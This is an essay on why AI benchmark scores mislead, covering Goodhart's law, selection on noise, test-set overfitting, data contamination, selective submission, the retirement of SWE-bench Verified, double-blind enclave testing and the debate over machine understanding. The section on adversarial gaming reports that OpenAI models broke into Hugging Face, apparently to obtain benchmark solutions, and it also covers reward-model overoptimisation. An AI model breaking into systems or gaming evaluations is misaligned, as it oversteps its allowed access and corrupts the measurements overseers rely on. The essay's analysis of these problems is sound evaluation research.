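Once a test becomes a standard part of development, as Anthropic's simulation has, developers have a reason to raise the score itself, and it may rise faster than the quality they wanted to measure. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone tries to use them for control.

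*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often treat as one. The simplest, called regressional, is selection on noise. A score is the system's true ability plus some error, so even if everyone is honest, anyone who picks the highest score is picking partly for ability and partly for luck.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Similarly, on a benchmark where 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a rise from 60% to 90% probably means that a model knows more, but a model can score above 95% only by matching some of the wrong keys. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than selection on noise, because the change can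 be sharp.

In the causal variant, developers optimise for something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies the training of language models against an automatic judge, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the judge may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

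In the adversarial variant, someone games the measure deliberately. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. A developer who trains a model on the test answers is doing much the same. Models can also game a measure themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility out in 2022 because its models weren't capable of it. Some later models evidently are, since OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, apparently to get the solutions to a benchmark.

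### Picking the best of many scores

Selection on noise is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a system that are all equally good, and measures each with a standard error of one point. If Φ(x) is the chance that a single normally distributed error is below x, the chance that all 100 errors are below x is

Φ(x)^100

This reaches one half at about x = 2.46, and the largest of the 100 errors is 2.5 points on average. The highest-scoring version therefore appears about 2.5 points better than it is, although all 100 are equally good. The average overestimate is 1.5 points with 10 versions and 3.2 points with 1,000.

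If the versions really differ, selecting the top scorer tends to find a better one. If their true abilities have a standard deviation of 2 points, with the same error of 1 point, their scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or 2.24 points, and the best of 100 scores about 5.6 points above average. On average, 2² / (2² + 1²), or 80%, of that lead is real, so the selected version is about 4.5 points better than average and its score overstates its ability by about 1.1 points. Testing it again on new items would give an unbiased score.

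Larger errors can make selection worthless. Suppose one version in 100 saw the test answers in training, which adds 30 points to its score. A batch of 100 versions has a 63% chance of containing at least one such version, and a contaminated version will nearly always win, however good it is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Goodhart's law is more likely to apply when the discrepancy is long-tailed, so a few badly inflated scores can matter more than a lot of ordinary noise.

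### Why reusing a test set should cause overfitting

The 100 versions above were fixed before anyone saw a score. In practice, developers look at each score before deciding what to try next. Blum and Hardt point out in *The Ladder* (2015) that much of the standard theory then no longer applies, because it assumes that the system doesn't depend on the test set. The system may overfit, which means it does better on the particular test items than on new cases from the same source.

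An extreme example shows how much the scores alone can give away. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 55%. But the guesser can also use the other scores. They reverse all the answers in every set that scored below 50%, and then answer each item by majority vote across the sets. Each set now agrees with the right answers slightly more often than chance, by about 0.4/√n, or 1.3 percentage points, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With k sets and n items the expected score is about

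Φ(0.8 √(k/n))

which here is 79%. On new items the guesser would still get 50%. They never saw a single answer, only their own scores.

Keeping the test items secret therefore doesn't fully protect them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated scoring as a slow leak and gives the example of ARC Prize, a competition based on the ARC-AGI puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, which is very few tasks for that much use. The standard error of a score on 100 tasks is up to 5 points, so the best of 10,000 equally good and independent entries could score 19 points too high. The true bias must be much smaller, because real entries differ in quality and make many of the same mistakes.

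### What reuse did in practice

By this reasoning, ImageNet should have become a much less reliable test by 2019. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this with the rebuilt ImageNet test set and a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. A model could do worse on the new images because developers had adapted to the old test set, because the new images came from a slightly different population, or because the new sample was unlucky. Bad luck couldn't explain a large drop, since the new sets had 10,000 and 2,000 images respectively, and their 95% intervals were about one point either way.

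To separate the other two, the researchers compared older and newer models. If developers had been overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. They lost the least:

| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 times |
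| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 times |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 1.3 times |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.6 times |

Across all the ImageNet models, each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the gain was about 1.7 points. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptation was unlikely to have caused the lower scores on the new tests and that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models scored almost exactly the same as on the original ImageNet test.

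Part of the ImageNet drop came from noise in how the new test images were selected. The researchers had matched new images to old ones by how often online workers agreed that an image fitted its label. They estimated that rate from a limited number of workers, so some unclear images got in by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the rates again and corrected for this. Only about 3.6 (± 1.5) of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

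Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, usually divides each test set at random into a public and a private part, and participants see only their public scores until the end. The two parts hold the same kind of data, so a gap between the scores mostly reflects adaptation to the public part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It looked most closely at the four largest scored by accuracy, one of which had 35,247 submissions. Public and private accuracy were nearly the same in these four, and even among the top 10% of submissions the gap was only about one percentage point.

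Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps. Four had very small test sets or data from only a handful of people, and in the fifth the two parts weren't random samples of the same data. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, which is a hundred times the size of the ARC set. They did find more small gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so some adaptation probably took place.

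Developers can overfit a leaderboard if they try. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle competition on the Higgs boson with nearly 2,000 participants. One team, which adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, came first in the public ranking but eighth in the final one. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) concludes that public leaderboards are easy to overfit. However, half of the competitions it plots were selected because they had the largest average gaps between public and final results, so the plots are good evidence that overfitting happens but not of how often it does.

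Ordinary developers probably overfit less than the random guesser because they mostly try changes that they expect to help on any data, and a change that does help raises both scores. Their models also tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less independent noise to select on.

These studies kept the same kind of data throughout, but *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) changed nearly everything. Its dataset matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images, but shares no classes with it. A program chose the images from a web crawl by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. The researchers took nine network designs, from AlexNet onwards, and trained each from scratch on the new data with the same tuning budget. The nine ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, but on both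 datasets the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet.

That impressive result covers nine designs chosen as major steps forward, so most were easy to tell apart. Rankings of closely matched models are less stable. On the rebuilt ImageNet, the top model fell to third place and the fourth-placed model rose to first.

### Rankings and failure rates

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from such results that rankings, not accuracy figures, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

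A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two network designs, but safety decisions usually depend on the error rate itself. The best CIFAR-10 model kept its first place on the new images and lost only 2.9 points, the smallest drop in the table, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A company that could tolerate a 2% error rate would have approved the model on the old test and rejected it on the new one.

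The two purposes even call for different tests. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that unreliable labels do little harm to a ranking, so that it is better to collect one label each for many items than several labels each for fewer. A simple calculation shows both why this works and where it stops working. If a fraction ε of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, a system with true accuracy a will score

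ε + (1 − 2ε)a

The measured score always rises with a, so the systems stay in the same order. But if 5% of labels are wrong, systems that fail on 0.1% and 1% of cases appear to fail on 5.1% and 5.9%, and nobody would guess from these scores that the better system fails a tenth as often.

Salaudeen and Hardt warn against applying their result about rankings to scores as measures of a model's capabilities. A ranking on a safety test can also show only which systems are safer than others, and the safest of ten systems may still be too dangerous to release.

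### Contamination and selective submission

Salaudeen and Hardt could give every design the same training data. Language model developers each choose their own, which usually includes much of the public internet and may accidentally include test items. This contamination can distort rankings as well as scores, because some models have trained on more of the test items than others.

One check is to write new items of the same kind, such as GSM1k, the newer set of arithmetic problems on which some models did worse than on GSM8K. Another is to look for signs of the old items in the models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and a 2026 study in which score inflation grew with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. If that holds generally, the problem is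 worst for the largest models, which people most want to measure.

A third approach compares items within one benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, models did better on the items most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. These gaps are weaker evidence of contamination than they appear, because common kinds of problem are likely to be both easier and better represented in training data. Some gap would therefore exist even if no test item had leaked.

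Hardt proposes training every model briefly on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all are equally prepared. That should give a fairer ranking. But it requires the right to train the model further, and the retrained model may fail at a different rate from the one customers use.

Developers can also distort rankings by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by letting users vote between two anonymous answers. According to Trask and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that one leading lab had tested 27 private variants there and then published the one that scored best. If the 27 had been equally good, the winner would have appeared about two standard errors better than it was. A competitor who submitted a single model would have had no such advantage. Some of the lead may well have been real, since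 trying many variants is also a sensible way to find a good one. The published score doesn't show how much was real, but new votes on the chosen variant alone would.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from problems that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Some of these tests rejected good repairs, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500, which it published in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Within a year or so, companies were regularly citing their models' scores on it in launches and sales presentations.

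On 23 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair fails if the programmer chose another name. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those in the bug report. For example, one report describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

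These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record. This is an example of the extremal variant. A model that was better at programming would almost certainly score higher up to about 70%, but near 80%, most of the remaining points were for tasks where programming skill wasn't enough.

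Points on a benchmark could come from something other than the skill it is meant to test. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that such a setting had probably arrived in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. An experienced user of that software might have remembered this too, but remembering it is a different skill from repairing code.

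OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the official solution to each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce parts of some solutions or task descriptions word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number. This leaves little doubt that the models had seen at least some of the tasks. The test doesn't show how much this raised their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate, so its statement that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks is plausible but not measured.

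Scores also depended on how people ran the test. Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that results improved significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded the software around the models. Epoch also deletes the later history of each project before a run, because it contains the human solution and a model could look it up.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and the cycle repeated faster. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By July 2026 OpenAI had audited this test too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. A review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

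The record score of 80.3% means the best model solved 587 tasks, but by the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents classed only about 30 of the broken tasks as too easy, because their tests accept incomplete repairs. Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 26 tasks whose instructions or tests should have worked against it. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI and Anthropic had both added footnotes about memorisation to their own scores that spring, and went on reporting the scores.

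### How well the remedies work

The obvious response is to keep test items private. Kaggle's private scores are good evidence that this works when the test set is large and developers get no feedback from it until the end. ARC Prize's test set had only 100 tasks, and developers did get feedback from it before the end. When a company keeps its own benchmark private, competitors can't check the test or train on it. Ganhotra mentions that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test and disclosed nothing about its tasks.

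Refreshing a benchmark's items avoids contamination for a while. LiveCodeBench, for example, dates its programming problems so that testers can use only those newer than a model's training data. But refreshing the items also makes scores harder to compare. Even the careful rebuilding of ImageNet changed every score by more than ten points, so 70% this year and 70% last year may mean quite different things. Scores can be compared safely only between models that took the same edition. Some researchers also collect new items that current models get wrong, to make the test harder as models improve. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems report a proof that progress on tests of this kind can stall after a few rounds.

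Audits are the best way found so far to detect faults in benchmarks, but they have a mixed record of preventing them. Three engineers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, but a later audit found that at least 82 of the 500 (16.4%) were faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. Faults become easier to find as models improve, partly because faulty tasks make up a larger share of those left unsolved, and partly because models can now do much of the checking. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the human reviewers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. Because finding faults gets easier as models improve, the worst ones tend to come to light after people have already used the scores.

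Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail listing review results, hidden test requirements, leak checks, and a second score on the cleanest items. The second score seems especially useful because it would show whether a model's lead depends on the less clean items. OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks after either audit, so outsiders can't use those audits to calculate such a score.

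A newer approach keeps the test questions secret while a developer's own model takes the test. Normally an outside tester has to send the questions to the developer's computers, where they might end up in future training data, or else ask for a copy of the model, which developers rarely hand over. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced an alternative at Google DeepMind. The tester sends the questions and the developer sends the model to a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner can't read it.

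The chip first produces a signed fingerprint of all the software it is running, and each side checks that it matches what they agreed on. They then upload the model, the questions and the code to run them. Nothing runs until each side has approved the other's code. Either side may hide secret parts of its code, provided the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions that can't send data out. The enclave then runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed on. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5%, and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

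An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and a few lines of a public dataset), according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This time the material was secret. The non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own prompts.

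The enclave's protection was incomplete. An enclave keeps data secret only as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against the user. Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model under test. Its services signed and verified the fingerprint, and some of its code was proprietary, so AVERI had to accept parts that outsiders couldn't inspect. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits and plan to reduce them. They publish no scores from the pilot, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure can be carried out, but not yet that it changes results.

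Even a perfect enclave would prevent only leaks during testing. A developer could still submit 27 variants and publish the best result, unless the tester limits the number of runs or publishes every result. The test items could also be as faulty as those in SWE-bench Verified, and fewer people could notice because the items are secret. An independent group would have to audit them under the same secrecy before anyone relies on the score.

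## Whether high scores show that a model understands

Researchers disagree about whether a score of 95% would show that a model understands a subject, even if the benchmark had no faulty items and no model had ever seen them. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense" (Mitchell and Krakauer, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, 2022). *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book from October 2026, still calls the field deeply divided.

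Part of the disagreement is over what "understand" means. Understanding a sentence can mean grasping its meaning, including what its words refer to and what the speaker wants. Understanding a problem can mean solving it for the right reasons. People also often credit someone with understanding because their competence carries over to new cases. A pocket calculator's competence carries over to sums nobody has typed into it before, but it doesn't know what the numbers refer to, such as amounts of money.

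Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of account of machine understanding. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it behaves well enough and succeeds on benchmarks. On model-based accounts, it also needs suitable internal representations of the world. A machine can therefore count as understanding on an ability-based account but not on a model-based one.

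### The argument from shortcuts

Sceptics argue that a high score can't show whether a model learned the intended rule or a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. Tests often contain shortcuts, and training changes a network in whatever way reduces its errors, so it reinforces a shortcut as much as the intended rule. A model that learned either one is therefore likely to score high.

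In terms of probability,

odds of understanding after the test = odds before × P(score | understanding) / P(score | shortcut)

If a model has a 0.9 probability of scoring high whether it understands the material or uses a shortcut, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and a high score doesn't help distinguish between these explanations. On a test where the shortcut would succeed only 5% of the time, the ratio is 18. This argument doesn't show that models lack understanding. Showing that would require evidence that a particular model uses a particular shortcut.

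Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test of BERT, an early Google language model. Each question presented an argument, such as that felons should be allowed to vote, and two statements, such as "Grand theft auto is a felony" and its negation. The model had to choose the statement that fitted the argument. BERT did nearly as well as people, but words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When researchers changed the data to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

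Similarly, an image recognition network labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures usually appeared with people. Geirhos and colleagues examined such failures across several fields in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), this line of research shows that networks tend to learn the easiest features that classify the training examples correctly.

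*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. A model can get this right by assuming that a sentence implies any sentence made of its words. But a model that uses this shortcut will also wrongly conclude from "The actor was paid by the judge" that the actor paid the judge.

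HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, and shortcuts of this kind give the wrong answer on half of them. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, a standard collection of inference problems, and tested them on HANS. The models were almost always right when the shortcut was right, but most of their scores were below 10% when it was wrong, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 84.1% on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs in which the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first.

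The MNLI training set helps explain this result. It has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right on 89% of the examples where it applies. The 261 exceptions make up 0.07% of the whole set. If the test set has a similar share, a model that gets every exception wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data. BERT did very well on HANS after this, but its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that ignored who paid whom therefore had nearly the same MNLI score as one that mostly took it into account. BERT had still learned the rule only in part. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the additional data, it did well on a few of the omitted types and scored 0% on others.

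Online workers also found HANS hard, getting 76% of a sample right, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the shortcut gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes. Those two figures are better evidence of how the workers solved the problems than their overall score is.

### Changing the wording of a problem

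HANS tested models that are now very old, and later studies tested whether larger ones, which can write out their reasoning, still depend on familiar patterns. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same steps. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Scores also varied between sets of 100 variants, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B.

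That variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone would produce some of it. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each problem would have scores spanning about 18 percentage points across 50 sets of 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this when only the names changed, but they give no pupils' scores to support that claim.

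Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. For each model they fitted

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + u

where p is the chance of a right answer, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. Including u prevents 50 versions of one problem from counting as 50 independent problems. Only 8 of the 20 models had a β₁ that differed significantly from zero. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed half of the eight effects. With only 100 templates, a real but small drop could easily miss significance, so this re-analysis weakens the original claim without refuting it.

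Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops when they added an irrelevant detail to problems, an experiment that Długosz and colleagues did not retest. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on such problems. Some models did no better even when shown eight worked solutions to versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail.

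Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason logically. Another possible explanation is that nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a reader might take the remark about small kiwis as a hint to leave those kiwis out of the count. Some people would probably make the same mistake, but finding out how many would require testing people on the same problems.

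Newer tests use the same approach. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) reports that distracting conditions lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 40.2%, but for Llama2-7B, a small model that was already two years old. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrites problems in emotional language and compares each with its original. If the new wording causes a new errors and corrects b old ones, the test statistic is

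χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

With 30 new errors and 20 corrections, χ² is 2, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 30 new errors and 5 corrections, it is about 18.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, question whether human exams should be used to test models at all. An exam can cover a subject with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example is enough to expose the mistake.

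Let f(x) be 1 if someone accepts x as a correct use of a concept and 0 otherwise. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually have. A "keystone" S is a minimal set of questions for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who answers every question in S correctly must understand the concept. The same is true of models only if they never misunderstand it in ways that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for when a model answers every question in S correctly but still has the wrong concept.

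"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treated a correct definition as apparent evidence that a model understood a concept, and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But on concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged about 28% of examples and failed 40% of the tasks in which they had to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

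The paper reports a score of 0.55 for misjudged examples, which is double the error rate, so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. But the post also halves the results for producing and editing, which the paper had not doubled.

The post's other objections are stronger. Students can memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people, and the paper has no measured human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition, and found only modest gains. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model also got the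 next ten questions right, which a model with 90% accuracy would do just 35% of the time.

The online workers who took the HANS test presumably knew what "paid by" means, but they got 24% of the items wrong, which would be 0.48 on the doubled scale. HANS and the potemkin test are too different to conclude that people would do as badly on the latter. Still, an error rate of this size can't by itself show that someone lacks a concept.

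Another of the paper's tests doesn't need a human baseline. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged its own work. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the test to ten mostly newer models and 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged 0.89 when judging their own examples and 0.67 for their own non-examples.

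A model's consistency is also a poor sign that it is right. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. This is fairly weak evidence of a trade-off, because the link rests on differences between ten models, disappears within any one model, and shrinks considerably without one of the twelve consistency tests. But it fits a distinction in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), which calls an explanation coherent if its steps fit together, and grounded only if the cause it gives matches what can be observed.

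### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make an argument about meaning that doesn't depend on any particular test result. They define meaning as a relation M between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (e, i) in the relation M links an expression e to an intent i that a speaker can use e to convey, and understanding e means recovering i. A model trained only to predict text is given many expressions but never the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn M. They cite Stevan Harnad's comparison with someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

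In Bender and Koller's best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It does well at small talk. When A describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without knowing what a coconut is. But when a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has no useful reply. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to the model GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

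The octopus story has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour, since current chatbots give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks. A defender of the story can reply that the internet contains plenty of advice on bears, while the octopus had heard only small talk. That may be true, but a defender who says this accepts that text contains much more of what a useful answer requires than the story suggests.

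The argument is also limited to systems trained only to predict strings, whereas many leading models process images and are trained further on human ratings of their answers. Images and ratings fall outside the argument's premise, although they don't prove that a model grasps meaning. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the premise, arguing that "grounded meaning" is a requirement of particular linguistic theories and that language consists of relations between words. Benchmark scores can't settle this dispute because the two sides disagree about what there is to measure.

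Mitchell and Krakauer describe two camps in the debate over whether language models understand. Sceptics point out that people know what a tickle is because they have felt one, and that people readily see a mind in any program that talks. The other camp points to benchmark results, and some of its members hold that a word gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer think that human understanding rests on compact causal models. For example, Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the motions of the planets, but Newton explained them with one force. They leave open whether language models form concepts of this kind, or whether an enormous number of correlations could serve the same purpose. They also ask whether relying on such correlations should still be called a "shortcut" if they could.

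### Evidence from inside the models

Keller and Eisenmann review several attempts to look for such concepts directly. In one, researchers recorded the activity inside a small model, Llama-3-8B, as it processed true and false statements. A simple classifier used this activity to distinguish true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. In another, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin, so it took two steps rather than linking Dallas directly to Austin.

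The second result is stronger evidence of reasoning than the first, because a model can represent a fact without using it. BERT almost certainly represented which noun was the subject of a sentence, since it did well on grammar tests that depend on this, but it still scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swapped subject and object. The tracing method follows what feeds into the answer, though so far it works only for some prompts.

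Evidence from behaviour can also support both sides. In one kind of false-belief test, a person sees an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. A child who understands beliefs will expect the first person to look in the old place. GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds on 40 newly written false-belief tests. But GPT-3.5 failed when tests were changed slightly. In a standard version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so someone who finds it will think it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would believe the label when the bag was transparent.

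Tomer Ullman, who ran the test with the transparent bag, concluded that the models probably had no such grasp of other minds. Pi and colleagues later found that many of these errors disappeared when the problem spelled out what the change implied, for example that the person could see inside the bag. In those cases, the models had apparently misunderstood the bag rather than the person's beliefs. This is a good reply to Ullman, but it also gives Bender and Koller some support, because anyone who has handled a transparent bag knows without being told that people can see inside it.

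Keller and Eisenmann reject two common reasons for dismissing machine understanding. One is that predicting the next word is too simple a goal to produce anything sophisticated. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form friendships. The other is that understanding is all or nothing, so any mistake a person would not make proves that a model has none. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar middle position, crediting models with functional understanding in limited domains while noting that they lack bodies and do not keep learning from experience.

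### The proofs of 2026

In autumn 2026, the debate gained a new kind of evidence from mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention two examples in the introduction to *Humanity's First Exam*. One is formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization in Lean of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

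Models could not have recalled these results, because nobody had found them before. On GSM8K, a model can get full marks through faulty reasoning because only the final number is checked, but a proof checker verifies the steps as well. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians meant, since a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

Trial and error alone can't explain how a system finds a long proof. If a proof took 200 steps, and only one of ten options worked at each step, a blind search would succeed once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. The system has to recognise promising steps most of the time. It may still fail many times before it succeeds, and where people assisted, they may have supplied some of the ideas.

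The proofs are therefore very strong evidence that the models' competence carries over to new cases, and good evidence that models can reach mathematical results for the right reasons, at least in the sense that every step follows from earlier ones. They are much weaker evidence about whether models grasp meaning. A proof checker works on form alone, so Bender and Koller could accept every line of a proof about fluids and still deny that the model knows what water is.

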